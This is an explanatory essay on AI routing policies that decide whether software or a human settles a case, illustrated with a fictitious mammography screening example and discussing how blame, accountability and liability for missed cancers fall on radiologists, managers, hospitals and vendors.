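# Who is responsible when an algorithm decides which human decides

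## What is a system that decides who decides?

Some AI systems decide some cases themselves and pass the rest to people. In breast cancer screening, software can score mammograms for signs of cancer, label those with low enough scores normal without a radiologist seeing them, and send the rest to doctors. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a workflow like this in the public screening programme of Córdoba, Spain. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that two doctors also read every exam in the trial as usual, including those the software labelled normal.

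If one of the unopened scans does show a cancer, it is hard to say whose mistake that was. The model gave the scan too low a score, and under the rule, that score meant no doctor had to look at it. Somebody chose the rule's cut-off, and a hospital decided to run its screening this way.

The routing policy is the rule that determines whether the AI or a person settles a case and, where several people are available, which person. It may be a single number that somebody typed into a settings page, or a second model that engineers trained for the purpose. A kept case is one that the AI settles without anyone looking at it, and a deferred case is one that the policy sends to a person. Coverage is the share of all cases that the AI keeps.

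Such policies appeal most where most of the work is routine. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of software that separates normal from abnormal images without a radiologist, between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays are abnormal, so radiologists mostly look at healthy lungs. Outside medicine, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of Facebook, where an algorithm filtered out the easily detectable bad posts and human moderators screened the rest.

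A routing policy differs from software that only advises a person who still decides every case. It also differs from delegation by the person. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) analyses that arrangement, in which the person looks at the case first and chooses whether to hand it to the machine, as a driver does when she switches on a self-driving mode. Under a routing policy, the radiologist doesn't make that choice and never learns that the scans the algorithm keeps existed.

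### How a routing policy chooses

The simplest policy is a fixed confidence threshold. The model scores each case, and the policy compares the score with a number that somebody set in advance. Medical screening needs only one threshold. The AI clears every scan that scores below it, and doctors review the rest. A bank that checks applications for fraud might use two thresholds, so that the AI approves low-scoring applications, refuses high-scoring ones and leaves those in between to staff.

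*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that each tightening of the threshold makes the kept cases safer only if there is no band of confidence in which the model is right more often than it is on all the cases above that band. This condition can fail when the world has changed since the model was trained. In a test on film ratings split by date, a confidence signal that counted past observations violated the condition as often as leaving cases out at random did. A hospital that replaces its scanners might have a similar problem.

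A fixed threshold also ignores how well the person who receives the case would judge it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is bad at spotting the kind without pigment. A threshold on the model's confidence would send those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain diagnosis.

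The remedy is to compare the two. Write $L_M(x)$ for the loss to expect if the model's answer on case $x$ stands, and $L_P(x)$ for the loss to expect if the person decides. An expected loss is the probability of each possible error multiplied by how bad that error would be, summed over the errors. Write $c(x)$ for the cost of asking the person, such as a radiologist's time. The rule is then to defer when

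$$L_P(x) + c(x) < L_M(x).$$

If all errors are equally bad and there is no penalty for asking, this means sending the case to whoever is more likely to get it right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this is the best possible policy under those conditions. A fixed threshold is a special case. Madras and colleagues showed that the two approaches are equivalent when the person's expected loss is the same on every case, as it would be for an expert who never errs.

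A working system has to estimate $L_M$ and $L_P$ for each scan because neither can be looked up. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, did this with photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for eye damage from diabetes. They built separate predictors for the algorithm's error and the doctors' error on each photograph, ranked the photographs by the difference, and gave the algorithm those where its predicted advantage was greatest. Doctors alone made errors on roughly 5.5% of the photographs and the algorithm alone on 4%, while the best split between them reduced errors to about 3.5%. Giving the algorithm every photograph was not the best policy, even though it beat the doctors on average, because it made no errors on about 40% of the photographs but did much worse than its average on a small set.

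Mozannar and Sontag used a toy example to show a weakness of estimating the two errors separately. Suppose a population has a large group and a small one, a doctor diagnoses the large group perfectly, and a model can only separate sick from healthy with a straight line. If the model is trained by itself, it is fitted to both groups and probably serves neither well. It would be better to fit the model to the small group and leave the large one to the doctor, but training that ignores the doctor cannot produce this division.

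Madras and colleagues called the alternative *learning to defer*. Engineers train the model and the deferral rule together, using the errors that the model and expert make as a team. In Mozannar and Sontag's version, "defer" is one of the answers the model can give, alongside the possible diagnoses. For each training case, the developers have the correct diagnosis and the expert's. Training raises the score of the correct diagnosis and, when the expert was right, also raises the score of "defer". In use, the system gives the diagnosis with the highest score, or defers to the expert if "defer" scores highest. The only information the method needs about the expert is a sample of past decisions. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, it learns the optimal rule.

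Joint training has a drawback that bears on who should answer for a mistake. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue against it for real workplaces, because the model learns to neglect the cases it is meant to pass on and ends up weakest on them. If staff are off sick, the model may have to take those cases after all. The objection seems right to the extent that staffing is unpredictable, as it is in most hospitals.

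### A running example

A fictitious example will help in following a fault through such a system. A screening service takes 10,000 scans, of which 100 show cancer. If doctors read every scan, they miss 18 cancers. The service then installs a routing policy with a threshold at which the AI keeps 7,000 scans. Later, somebody moves the threshold so that the AI keeps 8,000.

| | Doctors read everything | AI keeps 7,000 | AI keeps 8,000 |
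|---|---|---|---|
| Scans that doctors read | 10,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Cancers among kept scans (all missed) | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Cancers among scans that doctors read | 100 | 95 | 88 |
| Cancers that doctors miss | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| Total missed | 18 | 15 | 21 |
| False omission rate of kept scans | – | 0.07% | 0.15% |

The false omission rate is the share of cases cleared as negative that are actually positive, here five in 7,000 and then twelve in 8,000. At 7,000 kept scans, the service misses 15 cancers, three fewer than it did without AI, with less than a third of the reading, though nobody looked at five of those 15. At 8,000, it does worse than it did without AI. Someone who saw only the row of false omission rates might well approve either threshold, because both rates look tiny.

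The improvement from 18 to 15 depends on the assumption that doctors read the deferred scans better than they read the full stream. If their reading stayed the same, they would miss the same cancers as before among the deferred scans, and the AI would miss its five. The total would be between 18 and 23, depending on how many of those five the doctors would have missed anyway. In these figures, then, the whole gain comes from better human reading rather than from the AI finding cancers that doctors overlook.

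Raghu and colleagues give some support for the assumption, since part of their gain came from spending the freed effort on the remaining photographs. With the effort that 10,000 single readings take, a service could have each of 3,000 deferred scans read three times. But their improvement came from pooling several doctors' recorded judgements rather than from one doctor reading more carefully, and a service that used the AI to cut its staff would lose it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports evidence against the assumption. In a survey experiment with written cases, clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained missed more of the patients who needed treatment.

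The move from 7,000 to 8,000 scans also shows that a threshold sets a trade-off between doctors' readings and missed cancers. The extra 1,000 scans contain seven cancers. The AI misses all seven, while doctors would have missed one if their accuracy on the other scans stays the same. The service therefore saves 1,000 readings but misses six more cancers. Under the deferral rule, leaving false alarms aside, having the AI keep those scans makes sense only if avoiding one missed cancer is worth fewer than about 167 readings (1,000 divided by six). Moving the threshold implies that judgment, though the person who moved it may never have thought about it in those terms.

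### When there are several people to choose from

In a hospital or bank, the routing policy may have to choose among several employees. To extend the rule to them, the policy adds each available person $j$'s expected loss $L_j(x)$ to the cost of asking them, $c_j(x)$, and compares these totals with the model's expected loss. The case goes to the option with the lowest value. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) derived the version without costs in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*. In that version, the AI keeps the case if it is more likely to be right than every expert, and otherwise the case goes to the expert most likely to be right.

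That choice relies on estimates of each expert's accuracy, which can be wrong. Verma and colleagues showed that under one common training method, the estimate for each expert depends on the estimates for all the others, so an error about one radiologist is likely to spread to her colleagues. The method can even produce a probability above one. They proposed a second method that scores each expert separately and avoids both defects in theory, but in practice they found trade-offs between the two methods.

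Workload is a further difficulty. In a study of bank fraud alert review, Alves and colleagues point out that if one analyst is better than the model and every colleague, the rule sends that analyst every case. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem, in which a small group of experts is preferred for most cases. Alves and colleagues therefore capped each analyst's caseload and had software search for the assignment with the lowest weighted total of errors, with missed frauds and false alarms weighted differently. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, this reduced the total by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives they tried.

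Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) reached a similar result in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*. Each person or model has a target share of the work, say 90% for the AI and 10% for a human expert. The best policy gives each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a "shadow price" for that person's or model's time. In their working version, this penalty rises when a person or model has received more than their share and falls again as their share returns to the target. A radiologist can therefore lose a case to a less accurate colleague because she has had too many that week, which is sensible as an overall policy but may be worse for the patient.

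The threshold for deferring to a human can change with the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that defers when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the full cost of one more deferral, including the delay to later cases. When the queue is full, the AI decides every new case itself. Under such a policy, the same scan could go to a doctor on a quiet morning and stay with the software on a busy afternoon, even though nobody had changed the settings. The analysis simplifies the mathematics by assuming that experts never make mistakes, so it leaves out the errors people may make when they have a long queue to work through.

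### Who is involved, and how a case goes wrong

In the running example, one company makes the model that scores the scans, and the same company or another makes the routing policy. Someone sets the threshold, perhaps a manager in a regional screening office who is trying to shorten a waiting list. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A radiologist receives the deferred scans, and the results affect the women who were scanned.

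These roles do not always fall to separate people. When the model and the routing policy are trained together, it may be impossible to tell which one failed. Where the threshold adjusts automatically, as in the system that Saketos and colleagues describe, no manager picks 7,000 or 8,000. But someone must still enter the costs of a wrong answer, an expert's review and a delay. Those costs determine the threshold, so whoever enters them has arguably set it, perhaps without seeing it that way.

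Systems that decide who decides can also affect people outside medicine. In *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for research on routing fraud checks, the cases are applications to open a bank account. A false alarm can leave an honest applicant with no account and no access to credit, and models trained on the data tend to raise more false alarms about people aged 50 and over. The worse error for these applicants is a wrongful refusal, whereas in medical screening it is a wrongful all-clear.

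A case can go wrong in four main ways. The first is that the AI keeps a case and gets it wrong, which accounts for the five unseen cancers. This error tends to go unnoticed. Saketos and colleagues note that a system learns the right answer only for the cases it defers, so early good luck can make it overconfident about some type of case, and it then stops collecting the evidence that would correct it. A screening service may learn of a wrongly kept scan only when the woman comes back with a lump.

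The routing policy may also defer the case to a person who misjudges it, as happens with the other ten cancers. Some of these are simply human errors, but others may also result from the routing. In the melanoma example, if the model would have been right and the developers could have known that this doctor was weak on this type of case, then the doctor made the error, but the policy contributed by sending her the case.

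The policy may also send the case to the wrong person, such as a general radiologist when a breast specialist was free, or to the right person at the wrong time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. This means more false alarms, but not necessarily more missed cancers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day spent interpreting 162 cases, compared with a typical load of 50.

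To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues designed a policy that counts the cases a person has already handled, and Mou and colleagues designed one that tracks whether the person's recent answers were correct. Each policy did better than methods that treat human accuracy as constant, but only in tests with simulated experts. Both let the AI keep more cases as the person tires, which reduces the risk from human fatigue but increases exposure to the AI's mistakes.

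The example's figures do not separately count misses caused by a wrong assignment or an overloaded reader. These are included in the ten cancers that doctors missed, and the file for each one names a radiologist.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People who ask who was responsible for a missed cancer may be asking about moral responsibility, accountability or liability. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, which usually depends on whether they could have acted otherwise and whether they knew or should have known what might follow. Accountability is the duty to answer to someone who can impose consequences, such as a hospital board or a regulator, by explaining and justifying what was done. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty.

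Blame, the duty to account for a decision, and the duty to pay compensation can fall on different parties in the same case. Suppose the manager moves the threshold to 8,000 after the software company wrongly assures her that this won't cause any more cancers to be missed. She controlled the decision but didn't know its effect, so she may deserve little blame, unless she ought to have asked for the figures. She still has to account for the decision to the board. The hospital may owe compensation even if nobody who works there behaved badly, depending on the law. The radiologist had no control over the kept scans and did not know they existed, so it is hard to see how she could deserve blame for any of the twelve cancers among them.

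The answer also depends on who is asking. With the threshold at 7,000, the hospital can tell its board that it now misses 15 cancers instead of 18. One of the five women might reply that a doctor reading every scan would have found hers. Both statements can be true because the policy helps some women and harms others.

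## Why does blame fall on the person who receives the case?

In the running example, routing raises the share of cancers that doctors find among the scans they read from 82% to just under 90%. But they also miss more cancers per thousand scans read: 1.8 when they read everything, 3.3 when the AI keeps 7,000 scans and 4.5 when it keeps 8,000. This is because the policy removes mostly healthy scans and leaves the doctors with nearly all the cancers. A manager who judged radiologists by misses per thousand scans would conclude that their work was getting worse.

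A better statistic would fix that. It is harder to correct for how routing changes people's judgement, or for how readily onlookers blame whoever handled the case last.

### How routing changes the work

Most research on deferral treats a person's accuracy as fixed, whatever cases the policy sends them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Too Much of the Same*. They started with chest X-rays, in which pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, appeared in 3.21% of the training images. When each method was set to defer 10% of the images, a confidence threshold deferred 48.3% of the pneumothorax cases, a rule that weighs the model's confidence against predicted human error deferred 46%, and joint training deferred 38.1%.

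A doctor probably ought to see those cases, so this is not a fault in itself. But it means the images she receives are not representative of the hospital's patients. If pneumothorax were as common in use as in the training data, it would make up between 12% and 16% of the deferred images, four or five times its usual share.

To test whether a skewed mix of cases affects the people who judge them, Pesenti and colleagues recruited 300 participants online and excluded those who repeatedly left the browser tab, which left 226. Each participant read that an AI model had handed them 150 images of galaxies because involving a person seemed safer, and then classified every galaxy as smooth or non-smooth. One group got an even mix, one got 90% smooth galaxies and one got 10%. All three groups' images came from the same two pools, so they differed only in the proportions of smooth and non-smooth galaxies.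 Participants were not told during the task whether their answers were right.

People who saw an even mix were right on 72% of smooth galaxies, compared with 62% for people who saw mostly smooth ones. The group that saw mostly non-smooth galaxies also did worse than the even group on non-smooth ones. Each skewed group was weakest on the kind of image that made up nine-tenths of its work, and its raw accuracy was about 65%, compared with 75% for the even group. When the two kinds of galaxy were weighted equally, the groups did not differ significantly overall.

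This is the opposite of what one would expect from research on visual search. People tend to miss rare targets, such as weapons in airport luggage, so the errors should have been concentrated on the rare kind of galaxy. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix than they got and lost confidence, much as students who have answered B four times in a row on a multiple-choice exam start to doubt the fifth. The answers fit this account. In the skewed groups, the longer the run of identical answers before a switch, the more likely the switch was to be wrong. The even group showed no such pattern.

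The researchers call that analysis exploratory, and their participants were laypeople sorting galaxies for a small fee. A radiologist who has spent years reading mostly healthy scans presumably doesn't expect half of them to be abnormal.

For radiology, the result implies only that accuracy measured on one mix of cases may not hold on another. The radiologist doesn't choose the mix. The result does not imply that routing will make radiologists miss more cancers. In the running example, routing raises cancers from 1% of what doctors read to about 3%, and if rare targets are easy to miss, making them less rare should help. If the galaxy effect carried over at all, it would show up as false alarms on the healthy majority.

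Earlier experiments had mixed results. According to Pesenti and colleagues' summary of them, Hemmer and colleagues found in 2023 that people felt more capable and more satisfied working on cases that a model had deferred than on cases drawn at random. This suggests that good routing can suit the people who receive the work, although people who feel capable may not be accurate. Bondi and colleagues found in 2022 that showing people the model's own prediction on a deferred case drew their judgement towards it. But Banerjee and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that hiding the prediction leaves people without help on the hardest cases. The survey experiment with clinicians suggests that even just telling people the AI has abstained may do harm. Whoever designs the radiologist's screen has to choose one of these options, and the choice may affect her error rate.

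The number of cases matters as well as the mix. The fatigue-aware policy of Zhang and colleagues relies on an assumed curve, not one measured in radiologists, for a person's accuracy during a session. Accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up and then declines according to

$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \bar{\rho}L)}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of cases the person has handled so far and $L$ is the length of the session. Accuracy falls from $w_{\text{peak}}$ towards $w_{\text{base}}$. The fall is steepest when the person has handled the fraction $\bar{\rho}$ of the session's cases, and $k$ sets how sharp it is. In one of the example curves, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and then falls towards 50%. It is down to 72.5% when the person has handled half of the session's cases.

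In this model, only deferred cases tire the person, so once she is past her peak, each one makes her more likely to err on the next. An error on her 150th case is then partly a result of the decision to send her the previous 149. She doesn't choose how many cases she receives, either. The people who run the system set a minimum and a maximum for the share of cases that goes to a human, and training penalises the policy for deferring too few or too many. To have the algorithm decide about 40% of cases itself, Zhang and colleagues set those limits at 55% and 65%.

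### The moral crumple zone

Someone who investigates a missed cancer will find the radiologist's report in the file, but probably no record of the state of her queue that afternoon. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often misplace responsibility in such situations. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

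Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they switched off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later wrote that the equipment was good enough that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

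The operators did make the accident worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the gauge they used instead was misleading. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble but kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Elish argues that blaming only the operators leaves out the people who determined what the operators could see and do.

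Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The other tried to push it down, but the controls gave neither pilot any sign of what the other was doing. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning came back. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, whereas American news outlets led with the pilots' role. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

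The lesson Elish draws from the crash applies quite directly to routing. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Once it has done so, the pilot is the only component left that can fail. A routing policy can work the same way. If it is specified to pass uncertain scans to a radiologist, it has worked correctly as soon as it passes one on, and any mistake after that counts as a reading error.

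Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer rather than the technicians. She suggests three reasons for the difference. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software error. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was patients' reports of pain. And the machine had plainly failed to do what its designers intended, whereas the systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 mostly worked as designed.

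These tests give different results for kept and deferred scans. A radiologist could not have known about a cancer on a kept scan, so she is in the technicians' position, and people should tend not to blame her. With a deferred scan, she had the image in front of her and the policy worked as its makers intended, so she is more like the pilots. Timing makes blame less likely in both cases, because missed cancers usually come to light slowly and without headlines.

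The best-known recent case is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the street. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Elish describes federal investigators' preliminary finding that the software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever its software was driving. Within days of the crash, however, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

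*When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) reports that a year after the fatal crash, prosecutors had cleared Uber of criminal liability, while the driver still faced a possible manslaughter charge. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Police believed she had been streaming a television programme, so she is not a clear example of an innocent scapegoat. But she was the only person prosecuted over the death, even though Uber's engineers had decided which brakes would work and had given her a task that people are known to do badly.

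### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, apply the argument to medicine. They warn that clinicians may be held legally liable for errors they had limited control over. They mainly address the usual arrangement, in which software advises and a doctor decides, but a deferred case also ends with a doctor signing the decision.

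Some clinicians already expect the blame to fall on them. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought a doctor who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, clinicians worried that patients' families could sue them for failing to act on a risk score or for acting too slowly. One imagined being off sick for a few days while a patient's warning went unread. Another thought the liability would be smaller if a whole team received the scores. These are fears rather than court decisions, but they too concern how a case can become someone's responsibility simply by arriving in her queue.

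Clinicians rarely pay damages themselves. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence, so the hospital or its insurer normally pays. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* accepts this but points out that a lawsuit can still damage a doctor's career and private life. It adds that if software companies are never liable for wrong outputs, they have little reason to make their software better than it needs to be to sell. The second argument seems to me stronger for routing, because only the people who build and configure the routing policy can improve it.

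### Whom people blame in experiments

Famous accidents may not be typical, so it helps to look at how people judge invented ones. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) presented stories about cars with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In each story the car killed a pedestrian, and participants rated blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. The table gives average ratings from the first study, which had 786 participants.

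| What went wrong | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drives towards the pedestrian, human fails to step in | 73 | 57 |
| Human drives towards the pedestrian, machine fails to step in | 78 | 53 |
| Human drives correctly, machine swerves into the pedestrian | 19 | 84 |
| Machine drives correctly, human swerves into the pedestrian | 87 | 16 |

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both did, they blamed the human more. The machine's blame rating fell because a person was present. In a car with two machine drivers that behaved in exactly the same way, each scored about 68. Participants had rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the gap. The gap disappeared in a further study where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five and there was no clear mistake.

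When a radiologist misreads a scan that the AI deferred to her, the case looks to an onlooker like the last row of the table. The AI made no diagnosis, so the only visible error is hers. Sending her that scan, or the hundred before it, may also have been an error, but people can't weigh that until someone points it out. Even then, the first two rows suggest that she would get the larger share of the blame.

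Awad and colleagues also found that people give some blame to those who had no control. In a second study, passengers in a fully autonomous car that killed someone received a blame score of about 30. A radiologist might therefore be blamed a little even for the kept scans, which the radiologist never saw.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to office decisions in four studies with 1,801 participants. People read about a two-member team at a bank that had done something wrong with loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants. They then divided responsibility between the members on a sliding scale, without being told which one was at fault. In every study, people assigned the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. This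 held even when they were asked to imagine being the human themselves.

Nyilasy and colleagues favour the explanation that people see an AI as having less freedom to act otherwise. In their second study, that perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. They found no support for two rival explanations, that working beside an AI threatens people's sense of their own worth or that people see the AI as lacking a mind. The effect was modest, though. In the first study, people gave themselves 41 points out of 100 when their teammate was human and 48 when it was an AI, which still left slightly more than half for the AI. The researchers also had not registered their plans in advance.

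Other experiments have found the reverse. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read a story about a user and an AI system and rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, contrasts Awad's result with that of Franklin and colleagues, who found more blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested. It also cites a survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

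People may blame whichever party they think made the decision, which would reconcile these results. They would blame an AI that seems to act by itself, but blame the human working with it if the AI seems to work within limits set by others. If so, the wording of an incident report could matter a good deal. "The system cleared the scan" draws attention to the system, while "the scan went to Dr Lee for review" draws it to Dr Lee. This explanation is a guess, because these experiments did not test the wording of reports or a system that chooses who decides.

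### How much of the argument survives

Elish's cases don't show that blame always falls on the nearest person, because she chose them to illustrate that pattern. She also says that she is studying perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) adds another case that fits. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide, although a confusing navigation system had contributed to the collision. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of that system for its other destroyers.

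Sometimes the blame falls on the organization instead. Boeing first blamed the pilots for two crashes of its 737 Max, which killed 346 people. Investigators then found a design flaw in the flight-control software and evidence that Boeing had misled the regulator about it, and the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud and take money from their wages without anyone checking the accusations. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. There was no clerk to blame, and the state refunded $21 million. To settle a class action, Michigan agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. That should protect claimants, though 44% of accusations were still wrong when a person had reviewed them, and a clerk could now be blamed for such mistakes.

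A more serious objection is that professionals accept responsibility when they take the job. Nobody forces a radiologist to sign a report, and patients would be worse off if she could excuse every miss by blaming the software. Crootof and colleagues agree that responsibility can be legitimate, provided the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A doctor who considers a program's advice and then decides may well meet this condition.

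For deferred cases, the answer can change from one scan to the next. The radiologist has the power to decide, because her reading is final. She may lack information if the screen doesn't show why she received the scan or the AI's assessment of it. Her judgment may be poor on this type of scan, as in the melanoma example. Whether she has enough time depends on how many other scans the policy has sent her.

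The reason for including a person also matters. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a person into an automated decision. The person may be there to correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for decisions, respect the dignity of those affected, or carry the responsibility. They may also be there to show that somebody has addressed the risks, slow the process down, preserve a job, or help users deal with the system. Each role requires something different. Someone meant to correct errors must be able to change the result, while someone there only to take the blame needs no power. Radiologists cannot catch the AI's mistakes on scans it does not send them, even if the hospital tells patients that this is their job.

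Elish's argument holds only in a narrower form. A radiologist who takes the job accepts a duty to read carefully every scan she is sent, and probably a duty to speak up when there are too many. She does not accept responsibility for which scans she is sent or how many, because she chose neither. For each of the ten cancers that doctors missed, a fair reviewer would therefore ask whether a competent colleague with the same queue, at the same hour and with the same information, would have found it. If most would have, the radiologist is largely at fault, but if most would have missed it too, the fault lies mainly with whoever set the threshold and the caseload.

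This test will not always favour the radiologist. If the hospital lets its doctors spend the time saved by routing on the remaining scans, a careless miss becomes harder to excuse than it was before the AI was introduced. If the hospital cuts staff instead, each doctor may have as many scans as before, with a larger share of difficult ones, and the managers responsible for the cuts should answer for some of what she misses.

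## Can responsibility for one outcome be divided by calculation?

If a radiologist misses a cancer partly because her managers cut staff and the routing policy filled her queue, each of them seems partly responsible. Several researchers have proposed formulas for calculating each share. These formulas can only apply if there is some responsibility to divide, and according to one influential argument, there may be none when machines that learn are involved.

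### Responsibility gaps

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it is in control and is responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what a machine that learns will do in a given case, because its behaviour comes from data and experience rather than written instructions. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold either responsible, and he calls the result a responsibility gap.

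One of his examples resembles a kept case. Software diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its programmers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. When a healthy patient gets a cancer diagnosis, the programmers have done their best, and no expert was there to check the result.

The screening service in the running example has doctors, and somebody decided that they wouldn't see 7,000 of the scans. That person couldn't predict which of those scans would contain a cancer but could have known roughly how many would. Matthias dismisses such statistics because a good average doesn't rule out an error in a particular case. I don't find this convincing for routing. Whoever sets the threshold chooses an error rate, and people are ordinarily responsible for risks they knowingly impose on others, even if they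 can't say who will be hurt. His argument has more force if the model keeps learning after installation, so that last year's error rate is a poor guide to this year's.

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) also resists the idea of a responsibility gap. It holds the designer responsible for the AI's performance, the physician and the institution jointly responsible for using it, and the physician responsible for acting on its output. This division works when the AI defers a scan to a physician, but when the AI keeps the scan, no physician acts on the output, so the physician's share presumably passes to the institution that chose not to involve one.

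*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the term "responsibility gap" covers four separate problems. In a culpability gap, something goes wrong but everyone has a good excuse. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, often because programmers and private contractors now make the real choices. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system don't see, or can't meet, their duty to prevent harm. The table applies each gap to missed cancers.

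| Gap | Kept case | Deferred case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Everyone may have acted reasonably | The radiologist made a visible error, so there is someone to blame |
| Moral accountability | No doctor can tell the woman why the AI cleared her scan | The radiologist can explain her reading but perhaps not why she received the scan |
| Public accountability | The service may not know how its supplier's model produced the score | The service may not know how the policy filled the queue |
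| Active responsibility | The company and the hospital may each assume that the other checked the threshold | Managers may assume that a doctor will catch whatever the AI passes on |

Deferral closes only the culpability gap, and it may do so by turning the radiologist into a moral crumple zone.

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but don't think they matter much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if engineers have kept the risk as low as feasible, both overall and for each person. At the 7,000 threshold, routing may meet that condition if each woman's risk is measured before her scan, but not if it is measured after the AI has kept a scan that shows cancer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable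 care means for AI, as engineers have for bridges.

Nyholm, Lang and a co-author argue for another way to fill the gap, in which those involved in healthcare AI voluntarily take on some responsibility for outcomes they are not strictly to blame for. A hospital could do this by announcing in advance that it will answer for every kept scan.

### Meaningful human control

Engineers and managers might also prevent the gap. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote mainly about weapons, where governments had called for "meaningful human control" without defining it, but they meant their account to apply more widely.

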